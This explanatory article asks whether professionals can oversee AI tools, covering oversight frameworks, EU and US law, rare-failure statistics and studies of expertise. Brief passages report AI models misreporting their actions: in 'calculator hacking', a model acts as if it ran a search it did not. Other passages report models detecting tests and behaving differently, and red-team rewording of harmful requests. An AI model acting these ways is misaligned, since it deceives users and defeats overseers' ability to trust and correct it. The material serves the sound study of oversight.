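# Can domain experts understand AI tools well enough to oversee them?

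## What does an expert need to know to oversee an AI tool?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system and step in when it threatens to cause harm. In medicine, law, engineering and finance, employers and lawmakers usually give that job to the professionals who use the tools. For example, a doctor checks an AI tool's reading of a scan, and a lawyer checks a contract that an AI tool drafted. These professionals are domain experts, who have long training and practice in their field but may not know how AI systems are built. They can oversee a tool only if they can tell when it is wrong, which depends partly on what they know about the tool.

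### Knowing the field and knowing the tool

A radiologist may read computed tomography (CT) scans of the head for an emergency department after software has searched them for bleeding inside the skull. The software can move a suspicious scan up her worklist, outline the suspect region, attach a probability and supply a pre-worded report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show when such a tool may perform poorly. This may happen if the patient moved during the scan, has had brain surgery or has calcium deposits that cause the software to err. It may also happen if metal or dense bone left streaks on the image, or if the hospital's scanners or patients differ from those in the training data.

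A radiologist learns in training what fresh blood looks like on a scan, what else can look like it, and how the patient's symptoms bear on the diagnosis. Her training doesn't cover whether a specific AI tool mistakes calcium for blood, or whether it does so more often on images from the older of her hospital's two scanners. She can learn that only from the manufacturer, from tests, or from a record of the tool's past mistakes. Knowing which scans are hard for people gives her a first guess at which are hard for the tool, but the tool can also fail on a scan that no radiologist would find difficult.

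Knowledge of the field is largely enough for diagnosis if a radiologist reads every scan from scratch and treats the software as a second opinion. But the software also affects the order of the worklist. If it misses a bleed, the scan waits among the routine ones, and her correct reading may come too late to help. Reading everything from scratch also gives up much of the time the tool was meant to save. Once she looks harder at some scans than at others because of what the software shows, she is relying on a mental model, a set of working beliefs about what the tool does and when it fails. Those beliefs can be wrong even if she is a very good radiologist.

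### Average accuracy, the reliability map and the full range

A tool's behaviour is a mapping from inputs and context to a distribution of outputs, and its record of right and wrong answers captures only part of this. If x is the input (the scan), c is the context (the scanner, the software version, the settings, any instructions from the user) and y is the output, the behaviour is the family of probability distributions P(y | x, c), one for every combination of input and context that can occur. For a conventional image classifier with fixed settings, each distribution usually assigns all the probability to one answer. A language model that samples its words can give different answers to the same question, so a single answer does not reveal the distribution.

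Someone can know this mapping at three levels of detail. The least detailed is average accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct over some population of cases. The second is the reliability map, which shows which kinds of case the tool handles well and which it does not. The most detailed is the full range of behaviour, meaning everything the tool may output, including rare outputs, across the inputs and settings it can encounter.

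A tool's average accuracy doesn't show where it is likely to fail. Suppose a tool that looks for bleeding reads 97% of ordinary head scans correctly but only 70% of scans taken after brain surgery. In a hospital where one scan in ten is postoperative, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 70%, or 94.3%. At a neurosurgical centre where half the scans are postoperative, the same software would average 83.5%. A radiologist needs to know the accuracy for each type of scan, because the average alone gives no reason to check postoperative scans more carefully. The radiologist would also benefit from separate figures for missed bleeds and false alarms, because the two mistakes harm patients differently and call for different kinds of checking.

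The map also leaves things out, because each entry is still an average. "97% on ordinary scans" does not describe the errors in the other 3%. Most might be faint bleeds that a second look would catch, but a few might be fluent pre-worded reports that place the bleed on the wrong side of the head. To anticipate that kind of error before it first appeared, an expert would need to know the full range of the tool's possible outputs.

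Different oversight tasks call for different grades.

| Oversight task | Knowledge of the tool that it calls for |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two tools | Average accuracy, measured on local cases |
| Accepting or overriding a single output | Reliability map, unless the expert can check the output fully by other means |
| Taking over when the tool reaches its limits | Reliability map, above all where its good regions end |
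| Noticing that a tool has got worse | Average accuracy and reliability map, both tracked over time |
| Letting a tool act with no review, or promising that it will never produce a certain output | Full range of behaviour, or a separate safeguard that blocks the output |

The exception in the second row is important. A lawyer who looks up every case that a drafting tool cites can find an invented one without a map. The map is useful where a full check is slow, expensive or impossible, and people tend to buy the tool for those tasks.

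### What overseers are there to do

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks in the use of an AI system" for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it; a colleague who happens to notice something odd is not providing oversight. Oversight is effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature on a form does not count unless it changes outcomes.

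Overseers can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank from least to most demanding. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them, which depends on both the person's skill and whether the errors are detectable at all. In synergy, the most ambitious aim, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that the two together outperform either alone. A hospital that says it keeps "a human in the loop" could mean any of these, and a radiologist who is prepared to handle handovers may be poorly prepared to achieve synergy.

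The same paper divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time, or case-level, oversight deals with outputs as they arrive, as when the radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. Systemic, or system-level, oversight looks across many cases and users. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers watch for shifts in alert rates, clusters of overridden outputs, or signs of drift, which is a change in performance over time because the tool, its inputs or the population has changed. They can retrain the tool, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it. In the compliance layer, regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies enforce legal and contractual duties, and can force retraining or withdraw a certificate. One person may work in more than one layer. For example, a radiologist may override a false alarm and then report that she has seen several like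 it.

People in these layers need to share what they know about the tool. If a tool misses the same kind of bleed ten times and ten different radiologists each catch one miss, the pattern is visible only in the pooled records. People in the systemic layer are therefore better placed to draw the reliability map, while people in the real-time layer need it when they make decisions. Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring works only if the relevant cues are available to overseers, who must also notice them and interpret them correctly. A radiologist who looks carefully at both the image and the tool's score can still misinterpret the score if she doesn't know that a confident score on a streaky image means little.

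Knowledge is also only part of what an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not give;
- epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it;
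- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull monitoring job can take away;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting goal that wins out.

Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If a hospital gives its radiologists a tool but withholds what it knows about the tool's failures, then on this account the radiologists may lack the epistemic access they would need to be responsible for missing a failure. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their account as a definition of legal responsibility, so it does not settle who would pay damages.

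Their analysis includes domain expertise as one of sixteen example factors that help or hinder oversight, along with training, time pressure and job design. They expect it to improve epistemic access because a physician experienced in diagnosing a disease will know better when a system gets the diagnosis wrong. That is plausible, but their paper is conceptual, and they say that parts of the mapping from factors to conditions still need considerable empirical research. Under their definition, an overseer can be ignorant of a great deal about the tool, as long as she knows enough to achieve the goals of oversight.

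### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without weighing the evidence against it. The radiologist might accept a false flag because the software drew a box around the spot. She might also glance at an unflagged scan and miss a bleed because she took the lack of a flag to mean the scan was clear. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely with a reliable, high-performing system, and that it is partly rational, because checking a good tool seldom turns up anything and the attention could go to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can harden into what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". A person who sees the machine's score before forming a view also tends to notice the evidence that agrees with the score.

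An overseer can also err by overruling a tool that was right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and general suspicion does not achieve this. Suppose a tool reads 95 out of 100 scans correctly. If a radiologist catches four of its five errors but also overrules five of its correct readings, 94 of the final readings are correct, one fewer than if she had accepted all of the tool's readings.

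In general, let e be the tool's error rate, d the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. Her review raises accuracy only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f.

If e is 5% and d is 80%, she can spoil at most about 4.2% of the correct outputs before she adds more errors than she removes. If the tool improves until e is 1%, the limit falls to about 0.8%, so a better tool leaves less room for mistaken corrections. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but in medicine they aren't, and a hospital might accept several extra false alarms for each additional bleed it catches. The formula still shows why the reliability map is useful. An expert who knows only the tool's average error rate has to doubt every output equally, but with a map she can focus on the cases where the tool is likely to be wrong and leave more of its correct outputs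 alone.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and in listed uses such as recruitment. The consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop or market the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

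Taken literally, this rule requires an expert to know more than the tool's average accuracy. To detect unexpected performance, the expert needs at least a rough idea of how reliable the tool is on the kind of case at hand. Its drafters also assumed that the provider knows the tool's limitations and can explain them in a form professionals can use, and that professionals will then recognise those limitations in real work. Critics argue that such rules can create an illusion of control.

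Article 14 governs how the provider builds and supplies the system, but the deployer, the organisation that uses it, must find a suitable person to oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system using the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where they control them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities. Article 26 therefore contains a case-level duty to put a competent person in charge and a system-level duty for the organisation. It does not specify whether "competence" means competence in radiology, with this tool, or both.

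The legal concept of oversight is narrower than the everyday one, according to a talk by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden, summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. Oversight under the Act takes place while the system is in use and requires a person who can intervene. It does not include other forms of human involvement, such as a review after an affected person complains. The overseer may be an employee who uses the tool for ordinary work, as the radiologist does.

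None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, chiefly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to a head-scan tool that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device.

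Several other changes in the Omnibus affect how much an overseer will have to know. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that buys an established scan reader in 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 26. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for AI in certain products where product law already gives equal or better protection. Article 4, which covers AI tools of every risk level, now requires providers and deployers to support the "AI literacy" of their staff, but not to guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual.

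US law focuses on whether clinicians can understand individual recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, which exempts it from the device rules enforced by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies this condition. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so the head-scan tool remains a regulated device however well its maker explains it.

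The American condition suits products such as a drug-dosing aid that displays the guideline it follows and the patient's kidney results. A clinician can check the aid's suggestion with medical knowledge alone, without knowing how the software tends to fail. But if the aid fails to warn about a dangerous combination of drugs, the screen shows nothing to check, and only someone who knew that the tool tends to miss such combinations would think to look for one. Article 14 does address that kind of knowledge, though in much vaguer terms.

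### How much understanding is enough?

Sterz and colleagues single out the requirement to understand a system's limitations as vague and wide open to interpretation, in contrast to the very concrete requirement for a stop button. Their own definition does not make it more precise, because it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and requires an overseer to be effective enough for the context. They leave aside how much is enough, which they call an open and important question. Lauber-Rönsberg raised the same question a year later, when she asked the seminar under which conditions oversight counts as sufficiently effective. Article 14 requires only that overseers have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". Technical standards may eventually supply the detail, and the European Union has included Articles 14 and 26 among the subjects for Commission guidelines, but the courts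 would have to decide in a dispute.

A hospital could argue that it has done its part once its radiologists have read a page giving the tool's average accuracy and the conditions in which it performs poorly. A regulator could answer that understanding a limitation means being able to pick out the affected scans on a busy night, and could ask the hospital for test results showing that its radiologists can do this. The wording of the two articles fits either position.

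## How much of a tool's behaviour can one professional ever see?

A professional who oversees a tool can learn about it by using it, much as doctors and lawyers learn their fields through practice. How much one person can learn this way depends first on how often the tool fails and how often they use it.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a professional uses a tool 20 times a day for 220 working days a year, or 4,400 times a year. Suppose also that the tool produces a dangerous output at random, about once in 100,000 uses. If p is the failure rate and n the number of uses, the probability that she meets no failure is

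(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

A professional who uses the tool for five years, or 22,000 times, has about an 80% chance of never seeing the failure. Over a 30-year career, or 132,000 uses, the chance is still about 27%. More than a quarter of such users could therefore retire and truthfully tell younger colleagues that they had never seen the tool fail in this way.

If 50,000 people use the tool at this pace, about 2,200 failures occur each year, or six a day. Fewer than 50 users would see two in the same year. Everyone else who sees a failure would see only one, which could be a fluke or part of a pattern that only pooled reports would show.

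Real failures may also cluster in certain kinds of case. A tool could fail once in 100,000 cases overall because one case in 10,000 is of a kind it gets wrong one time in ten. A specialist who sees one such case every week would meet about five failures a year, while most of her colleagues would never meet one.

A professional can also meet a failure without noticing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a fault in OpenAI's GPT-5 series that they call "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They found it in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. At that rate the professional would meet it once or twice a year, but the sum could be right and the reply could look normal.

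### What a clean record proves

A professional doesn't know the failure rate and has to infer it from her own record. Suppose she has used the tool n times and seen no failure. By the usual convention, she can rule out any rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the "rule of three", which says that if n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without such a complication still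 can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%.

| Clean record at 4,400 uses a year | Uses | Failure rate it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2,200 | Below about 1 in 730 |
| One year | 4,400 | Below about 1 in 1,470 |
| Five years | 22,000 | Below about 1 in 7,300 |
| 30 years | 132,000 | Below about 1 in 44,000 |
| 68 years | 300,000 | Below about 1 in 100,000 |

To show that the tool fails less than once in 100,000 uses, she would need 68 years of use without a failure. She is unlikely to use the same model for even five. Williams and colleagues drew their data from four successive GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* warns that users can't always see such updates. If the provider replaces the model every six months, the most she can ever show is that a model fails less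 than once in 730 uses, a rate that would mean six failures a year.

There is even less evidence for a reliability map, because it needs a separate record for each kind of case. If one head scan in ten is postoperative, a professional sees 220 of them in six months. If the tool makes no errors on those 220, that shows only that its error rate on postoperative scans is below about 1.4%.

The rule also assumes that she would recognise any failure. If she recognises only a share d of them, the bound rises to 3/(d × n). With d at one half, six months in which she notices no failures support a bound of about 1 in 370. The failures she is least likely to recognise may be the most convincing ones, so a clean record is weakest as evidence that those are rare.

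### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers met the same problem when computers took over critical functions in aircraft and nuclear plants. For some equipment in civil aircraft, the requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether any feasible amount of testing could show that software met such a target. They calculated what an observer should believe if she starts with no idea of the failure rate and then watches the software run for a time t₀ without failing. Her probability that it will run for a further time t is

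t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A failure-free period therefore gives only even odds of another period just as long. A professional with five clean years and no other evidence should put the chance of five more at 50%, and the chance of finishing the remaining 25 years of her career without a failure at about 17%. The 80% in the earlier example was higher because that example assumed the failure rate was known to be low.

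She can be more confident than this if she has good evidence from elsewhere. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, so they essentially have to believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins. A professional's confidence that a tool almost never fails likewise has to rest mainly on evidence that other people collected.

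Littlewood and Strigini also point out that programmers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. They add that a reliability figure holds only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. On this argument, a tool's good record at one hospital is weak evidence that it will work well at another with different patients and scanners.

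The same year, Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, calculated how long testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before it first failed. With ten thousand copies running together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

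Professional tools rarely have to meet such extreme targets. Butler and Finelli class failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour as ultrareliable and rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ as moderate. At 20 uses in an eight-hour day, a tool that fails once in 100,000 uses has a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is well inside the moderate band. An organisation could establish that rate if it were able to run 300,000 representative cases. A professional would struggle to do this alone because she sees cases only at the pace of her ordinary work.

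After running the cases, testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, as Butler and Finelli point out. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, 300,000 answers take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheaper computing had made very extensive testing feasible, so doubt had moved to other matters, such as whether the procedure for judging the answers was trustworthy. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

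### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Developers of language models have a similar problem. Their tests cover hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a way to extrapolate from the smaller scale to the larger one.

Their method relies on a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions. In the notation of the previous section, it is the sum of P(y | x, c) over all outputs y that show the behaviour. If a query has an elicitation probability of 0.001, someone who tries it once will almost certainly get a safe answer, but if 1,000 people send it, the chance that at least one of them gets the bad answer is about 63%.

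Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go as the number of queries grows:

1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer.
2. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
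3. They rely on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for many distributions log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b at the top end, which is a straight line.
4. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores, extend the line to the share 1/n for a deployment of n queries, and convert the score found there back to a probability.

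A test of 1,000 queries is large enough to observe the top 0.1% directly. A line extrapolated from the test results then gives an estimate for the top 0.001%, or about one query in 100,000.

They tested the method on queries designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances from versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is loose, since the true rate could be 1 in 100 when the forecast is 1 in 1,000. Developers can still learn something from such a forecast about failures that no test has yet produced.

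The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, though they note that adversaries adapt and that people use models in new settings. The distributions differ, for example, when a hospital starts using a general model for a task its developer never sampled. The forecast also covers only a behaviour that somebody has already defined and can detect. The line is based on ten points, so a different set of test queries can change it.

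### What developers can do that a user can't

Since 2025, researchers have found ways to measure rare outputs that need less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes comply with. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

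Sampling at that scale takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. With 500 samples, they can measure rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour), which users of a commercial product don't have.

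In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs. They needed only the ability to send queries, and as few as 200 evaluations. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, searches near them for worse, and multiplies the probabilities of the successive stages, so three stages of one in ten make one in a thousand. A determined user with some programming skill could do the same. But the prompts are artificial strings of word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A computer can also score the length of an output more easily than it can identify a subtly wrong diagnosis.

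No individual could come close to the scale of brute-force sampling. For *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding rare behaviours, Xun, Johnson and colleagues sampled 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a very small model. The professional with 4,400 uses a year would need more than 11,000 years to see that many answers to one prompt. *PosteriorBench* concluded that no existing method produces realistic examples of rare behaviour both efficiently and faithfully, so developers' view of such behaviour is incomplete too.

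Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have the evidence closest to real use. They take past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and use another model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This gives a forecast rate for each kind, which they compare with the rate in real traffic after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which was 21 times more common than forecast. They also say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

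Outsiders can run a rougher version on public collections of chats, but its forecasts are off by a factor of about 2.4 on average, instead of 1.75. Neither version covers much professional work. OpenAI's sample left out business accounts, requests from outside software, and every conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts don't cover a lawyer who uploads a contract to her firm's account.

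### Why trying a tool out is a weak sample

Before relying on a tool, a sensible professional tries it on some cases whose answers she knows. If it gets all of fifty cases right, the rule of three lets her be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 6%. Her cases are probably not typical, because those that come to mind tend to be textbook examples or well-known tricky cases. She also sees only one answer to each question, which she has asked in her own wording and with whatever background she happened to supply.

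How much the wording matters depends on the task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared prompt styles on the admission test for American law schools. The leading models scored 97–99% with no special prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a fixed answer format. But those prompts changed only the instructions around the multiple-choice questions. *FramingQA* (2026) changed the slant of the questions themselves in law, medicine and finance while keeping the facts fixed. High accuracy on each version did not guarantee consistent answers across versions, although the nine models tested were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the leading systems.

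Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, separated the effect of wording from the effect of chance. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive form ("Does X work for Y?") or a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). Two answers to the same positive question agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time, while answers to opposite forms agreed 72.0% of the time. The wording had a real but small effect, and most of the disagreement occurred even when the question stayed the same. Doctors who ask only once can't see either effect because they have no second answer to compare.

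Repeating a prompt would reveal random variation in a tool's answers, but it can also make the tool seem more stable than it is. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had language models pick the top 20 genes from a fixed table of results. Some models gave nearly the same list whenever the prompt was the same, but a prompt with a slightly different emphasis could produce a list with little overlap. The difference in emphasis may justify some of that change, but a scientist who always used the same wording wouldn't see the change at all.

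The context a model is given can affect its answer far more than the wording of the instructions. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, given the image and a written report. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave fairly consistent answers when the researchers reworded the instructions, and old reports about other parts of the body barely affected them. Both scored 83%. When they substituted text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18% for GPT-5 and 17% for Gemini 3 Pro. When they swapped the image instead and kept the text, accuracy stayed at 82%, so the models were mostly following the text.

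A radiologist who tried either model on properly filed cases would have seen 83% accuracy and no sign of this problem. She would have discovered it only by deliberately pairing an image with the wrong report, or by noticing a misfiled one. The experiment used a simplified yes-or-no task and an extreme mismatch, so the size of the drop won't carry over directly to a clinic. But it shows that a tool can look reliable on ordinary cases because two sources of information happen to agree.

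Angell and colleagues measured how rewording a request affects rare outputs, which a few trials are unlikely to reveal. They had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply was about one in a million. One rewording raised it to 19%. That was the highest of the 25 results for a request most professionals would never make, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

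Recent language models can also often tell a test from ordinary use, and they sometimes behave differently when they do. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real traffic, it mistook about 5% of the real conversations for tests. Many of those came from people informally trying out what the model could do. A professional who quizzes a tool before trusting it may therefore be having the kind of conversation that least resembles her daily work.

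### Does an overseer need only the failures that matter?

A defender of expert oversight could reply that nobody needs to see all of a tool's behaviour. A radiologist needs to know about missed bleeds and false alarms, not about prompts that make a model repeat itself forever. She can judge from her training which misses and false alarms would harm a patient.

The reply is sound when the tool does not need to be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could still reduce the risk because human surgeons themselves fail fairly often. If people make a serious mistake in one case out of 50, about 150 cases without one are enough to show that a tool does the same job better. The professional gets through that many in eight working days, provided that she can recognise a mistake and that the cases are typical. She will also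 encounter common weaknesses. If a tool misreads 30% of postoperative scans, she will see dozens of errors within six months, though she may not learn the pattern from them.

It also holds when she can check the dangerous part of every output, as a lawyer can by looking up each citation. Simple software can check outputs against a fixed limit, such as the maximum safe dose of a drug.

The reply doesn't hold for failures that are severe but so rare that any one user is unlikely to see them. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is trivial if each failure causes an hour of rework. But if each failure kills a patient, the 50,000 users in the earlier example would together see about 2,200 deaths a year, even though about 96% of them would see no failure in any given year.

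Oversight also fails when the professional knows which outputs would be dangerous but not which inputs produce them. The radiologist in Restrepo and colleagues' experiment would know at once that calling an abnormal chest normal is a serious error, but her training gives her no reason to suspect that a misfiled report would cause it. She needs to know this once she uses the tool to decide which images deserve a careful look, and she may never learn it from her own cases.

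## Does long use teach an expert where a tool fails?

Professionals who often see a tool's common errors still have to learn the pattern behind them from experience. Long before hospitals bought AI tools, psychologists had worked out when people can learn this way.

### When experience makes an expert

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that experience produces sound intuition only under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what the expert wants to know. Second, the expert must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which takes long practice and prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman was known for experiments in which people's intuitions, including those of professionals, went wrong, while Klein studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions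 were remarkably good. They expected to disagree on many points but found that they mostly agreed when they compared their evidence.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and found that they were using real cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because any public sign that a share will rise would already have moved its price.

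An expert can also learn the wrong lesson from an environment that is "wicked", a term Kahneman and Klein borrow. Their example is an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches seemed correct.

People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it is the nurse's kind or the physician's. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could see how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Confidence depends largely on how coherent the available information is, even when that information is flimsy. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by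 the environment it came from and the person's chances to learn there.

They also found that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are expert at some of their tasks but not others. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. By the same reasoning, a radiologist can be expert at reading scans but a novice at predicting what her software will do with them, and she may feel equally sure of her judgment in both tasks.

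### What feedback does a user get?

A programmer whose AI-written code crashes finds out in seconds. A radiologist who misses a bleed that the software also missed may hear about it only if the patient seeks care again, perhaps at a different hospital. A lawyer who accepts a badly drafted clause from an AI tool may not learn of the problem until the parties have a dispute years later, if at all.

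Professionals learn mainly about the outputs they check, because a wrong output they accept looks like a right one until something else exposes it. If they check the outputs they already doubt, they will see almost no evidence of errors they didn't expect. Hospital routine can make this worse. If a hospital orders follow-up scans mainly for patients flagged by software that detects bleeds, staff will keep finding bleeds in those patients, and the software's record will look good even if it misses many bleeds in other patients.

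Even experts who get prompt feedback may not learn how they would have done without the tool. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

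These programmers knew their projects very well and saw at once whether the code ran. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't see the tool's effect on any single task. The trial was small and measured speed rather than errors, but it shows that experienced people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it helps them.

AI may no longer slow programmers down. In February 2026 METR reported on a second round with newer tools, in which programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less time, again with a margin that included no effect. METR considered both estimates unreliable because many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and it thought the true speed-up was probably larger. The newer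 results don't show that programmers have become better at judging how AI affects their speed.

### Jagged performance

The first condition is regularity in the tool itself. A task's difficulty is one of the best cues professionals have for predicting how well a colleague will do it. A junior lawyer who handles a complex merger well can surely handle a simple lease. AI tools often break this rule because their performance is jagged, meaning that they do some hard tasks well and fail at others that look similar or easier.

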